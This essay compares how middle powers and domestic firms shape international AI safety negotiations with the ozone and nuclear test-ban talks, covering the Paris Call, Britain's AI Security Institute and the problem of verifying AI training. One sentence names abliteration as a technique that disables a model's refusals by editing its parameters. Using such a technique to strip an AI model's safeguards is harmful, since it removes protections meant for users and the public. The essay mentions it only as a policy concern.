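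The companies that signed alongside the heads of government included Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation where this was "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to be able to shut down any operations "within their control", a limit that suits Mistral because it excludes downloaded copies of Large 4.

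Another clause deals directly with open-weight models. The signatories recognised the danger of abliteration, a technique for disabling a model's refusals by editing its parameters, but wanted to address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. Mistral could hardly have signed a stricter clause. However, this doesn't prove that Mistral influenced the text, because Hugging Face, another signatory, had the same interest in preserving open-weight development, and nobody has published the drafts.

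The Paris signatories were more cautious about institutions than the Nordic leaders had been, agreeing only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. They also seem to have agreed on verification late, since the Canadian government's version leaves it out of the list of subjects that urgently need results, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include it. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power, Stanciuc reports, and the companies accepted no common limits on risk.

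France got promises from companies, while Norway and Finland got more governments to ask for a stronger institution. Mistral deserves little credit for the French result. Most of the companies that signed were foreign, and their executives had already come to Evian at Macron's invitation. Norway and Finland have not tried to hold a similar meeting, so we don't know whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have signed in Oslo.

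### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has gone furthest in acquiring technical knowledge without a large developer of its own. In 2023 the government put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. That June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

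POLITICO reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet let the institute test unreleased models as promised, and that Google DeepMind had come closest. Anthropic then gave the institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an updated Claude and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. The institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 advanced models in two years.

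The institute had no legal power to make the companies agree to any of this, but they had other reasons to do so. A government can draw on classified knowledge of biological weapons or cyberattacks that a private tester would not be allowed to hold. A company that submits to such tests also looks responsible, and may learn about a flaw before its customers do.

The institute hired people who had built or studied advanced models inside companies. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI, and the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield had worked at DeepMind. Its salaries were well above the civil service norm, though far below those at the companies. It could also offer staff access to models from several competitors, which nobody working inside a single company has.

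DeepMind's presence in London explains part of this. The company was founded there in 2010 and has been owned by Google since 2014. For years it drew AI researchers to the city, some of whom later wanted to work for the government without moving. It was also the quickest company to provide access, if POLITICO's account is right. But its presence doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, provided access to their models too. France had AI researchers, laboratories owned by Meta and Google, and Mistral, but it founded an evaluation institute more than a year after Britain did and with far less money.

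Britain also had money, researchers and an interested prime minister, so nobody can say how much it would have achieved without DeepMind. But the case shows that a local company can help in this way even if it is foreign-owned. Foreign ownership matters more for bargaining power, because Google's American parent company decides who may use DeepMind's models and the US government can restrict them. On the face of it, the US order of June 2026 barred even the institute's British staff from Anthropic's two models.

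The institute has given Britain a standing that few other middle-sized countries have. Britain helped found the international network of testing institutes that the Paris signatories want to build on. Stanciuc reported in September that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to broker a global AI agreement when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Good tests would help Burnham decide what to ask for, but the British government still has no obvious way to make Washington or Beijing agree.

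### The ozone talks

CFCs are gases that companies once made for spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. By the mid-1980s the European Community had overtaken the United States as the largest producer of CFCs, and it exported about a third of its output. ICI in Britain and Atochem in France were among its main manufacturers.

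In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research on the ozone layer but not to any cuts in CFCs. Finland, Norway and Sweden, none of them significant CFC producers, had proposed controls two years earlier. The United States and Canada came to support a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, which the United States had introduced at home in 1978. The European Community wanted a ceiling on production capacity, which it already had. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, observes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that each side was recommending rules it already met. The ceiling suited European companies particularly well because they had spare capacity. A factory running at two-thirds of its capacity can raise its output by half before it reaches such a ceiling.

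ICI and Atochem did inform European officials. Only the producers knew what they made, what a cut would cost and how soon they might have substitutes. According to Benedick, company executives sat on some European delegations, and the Community mostly adopted the position of industry in Britain, France and Italy.

This arrangement produced at least one sound argument. The Europeans wanted to limit production of CFCs rather than consumption because production was easier to check, since only a few companies made CFCs and many thousands of businesses used them. But a limit on production alone would also have protected European exporters, since importing countries could not have built their own CFC factories. The final treaty limited both production and consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. Governments could calculate this without inspecting every business that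 used CFCs.

Britain had excellent independent science to rely on. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. But the British government gave more weight to ICI's view of the costs and resisted deep cuts throughout the negotiations. West Germany was also home to a large producer, Hoechst, but under pressure from its parliament and environmental movement it came out for deep cuts in early 1987.

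DuPont, an American company, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and had long argued that the science was too uncertain to justify more controls. In September 1986 an American industry alliance accepted the need for international limits, and DuPont did the same within days. DuPont feared that the US government would otherwise restrict American companies alone and leave the market to European producers. It also believed it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation made customers willing to pay for them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont expected regulation to bring it a commercial advantage.

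By the end of the year, the US government was proposing a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 percent, far more than DuPont wanted, so the company did not dictate the American position. But DuPont was the largest producer, and once it had accepted the idea of a treaty, opponents within the administration found it harder to argue that one would ruin American industry. President Ronald Reagan approved a strong position in June 1987, and that September governments agreed in Montreal to halve consumption by 1999.

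Benedick recalls that some Europeans in the 1980s suspected the Americans of using an environmental scare for commercial gain, because they thought DuPont already had substitutes for CFCs. Mensch and Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, have voiced a similar suspicion about the American AI companies that want a slowdown. The Europeans were partly right about DuPont's motives, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer.

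The companies that held the European Community back also gave it much of its bargaining power, because its members made more CFCs than anyone else and no treaty could have worked without them. Mistral has no comparable share of the world's advanced AI. It can inform and slant the European position much as ICI did, but it gives Europe far less bargaining power.

### The nuclear test-ban talks

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. Britain had a seat because it tested nuclear weapons, while France, which did not explode its first bomb until 1960, did not have one.

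Lorna Arnold's *Britain and the H-Bomb* (2001) describes how Britain would not accept a nuclear test ban until it had tested a hydrogen bomb and secured access to American weapons designs, which it did through a defence agreement in July 1958. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan then became a persistent advocate of a ban. *Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Test Ban* (1981), by Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, describes Macmillan's repeated appeals to President Kennedy. But by 1963 Britain was testing its weapons in Nevada and relied on American help to keep them up to date. In Moscow that summer, the American envoy, Averell Harriman, did most of the bargaining over the treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

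Taking part in talks as a weapons state also meant facing demands from the others. When the three countries discussed a complete ban between 1977 and 1980, the Soviet Union asked for ten monitoring stations on British territory, the same number it would accept on its own, but Britain offered one.

Sweden joined the wider disarmament talks in Geneva in 1962 as one of eight countries outside the two military alliances, with Alva Myrdal as its chief delegate. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that might have been underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union regarded most such visits as spying. Distant instruments that could explain more of the tremors would leave the two sides with fewer visits to argue about.

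An earthquake happens when rock slips along a fault, whereas an explosion pushes outwards in all directions. When the initial shocks are equally strong, the earthquake usually produces stronger waves along the earth's surface. Scientists can often tell the two apart by comparing the initial shock with the surface waves, even when the recording station is thousands of kilometres away. Swedish defence scientists became expert at this and built an observatory at Hagfors, in western Sweden. They could record a Soviet test from their own territory without Moscow's permission.

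At Sweden's suggestion, the Geneva disarmament conference set up a group of scientific experts in 1976, and Swedes chaired it for the next twenty years. The group designed a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data and tested it in several large trials. Ola Dahlman, its chairman from 1982, describes the work with two colleagues in *Nuclear Test Ban* (2009). They are judging their own work, but others used it. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a network of 170 seismic stations, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

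Sweden's record is the best evidence that a country can gain technical influence in negotiations over something it does not have, but it needs some qualification. Sweden studied how to build its own bomb until the 1960s, so some of its experts had learned about weapons by trying to design one. American military money also paid for much of the world's seismology, as Kai-Henrik Barth shows in *The Politics of Seismology* (2003), and helped build NORSAR, Norway's large seismic array. And Sweden could not hurry the superpowers, which agreed to a complete test ban only after the Cold War. The treaty has still not entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

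### Expertise, commercial interest and verification

| Case | Home producer | Independent expertise | The producer's interest | Checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, ozone | ICI | Strong, but the government gave it less weight | Delay | Factory records and air samples |
| United States, ozone | DuPont | Strong | Worldwide limits, from 1986 | Factory records and air samples |
| Britain, test ban | The state's own weapons programme | Mostly inside that programme | To finish its tests and keep American help | Seismic stations |
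| Sweden, test ban | None | Strong | None | Seismic stations |
| Britain, AI | Google DeepMind, US-owned | Strong | Mixed | Tests, with the developer's consent |
| Norway, AI | None near the frontier | Limited so far | None | No agreed method |

Independent expertise helped Sweden more than Britain in the ozone talks. Both countries had good scientists, but Sweden's had no domestic producer to contend with, and the Swedish government wanted the agreement that their work made possible. Hiring evaluators will therefore not be enough to settle Europe's position on AI. The ozone hole did little to persuade the British government, and an accurate report from a public laboratory may have similarly little effect on ministers in Paris or Berlin if they have decided to shield a company from a limit.

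A producer can come to want an agreement, as DuPont did when it faced the prospect of national rules that would bind it but not its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar reason to prefer international rules to American ones. Mistral's position is closer to ICI's, because it benefits when others restrain themselves. The EU could change that by applying its own law strictly to Mistral, which would give the company a reason to want the same duties for everyone.

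How much countries without weapons or factories could contribute depended on verification. Sweden had influence because anyone with a good instrument can measure an earthquake. CFCs also leave traces that nobody can hide. In 2018 American scientists found from air samples that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and others later traced much of the rise to eastern China.

Training an AI model produces no such signal. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A country that found a reliable way to tell the difference could have the kind of standing Sweden had. It would need chips, engineers and access to a data centre for testing, but the data centre would not have to belong to a developer like Mistral.

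### Where the older cases stop being a guide

The older talks moved slowly compared with AI. The Swedish-led experts had twenty years to perfect their network, and the underground explosions they wanted to detect didn't change in that time. Even the fast ozone negotiations took 30 months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. At the pace Mozilla estimated for closed AI models, after 30 months of talks models would handle tasks about 44 times as long as when the talks began. A threshold chosen in the first session would probably be useless by the last, so a government needs people who keep up with the technology throughout.

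AI developers also have no obvious equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but a customer who wants a more capable model will not be satisfied with a safer, weaker one. A company that stops making CFCs also stops supplying them, whereas anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can keep using it after its developer withdraws it.

Private ownership of AI especially weakens the nuclear comparison. Macmillan, Kennedy and Khrushchev controlled the weapons under negotiation and could order their laboratories to stop testing. No Western government owns the leading AI models, and much of the knowledge a negotiator would need belongs to companies with a stake in the outcome. CFC makers were private too, but a chemist could analyse their product without their help. To test an unreleased AI model, a government needs the developer's consent,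 which Britain has relied on, or a law compelling access, which the AI Act only partly provides.
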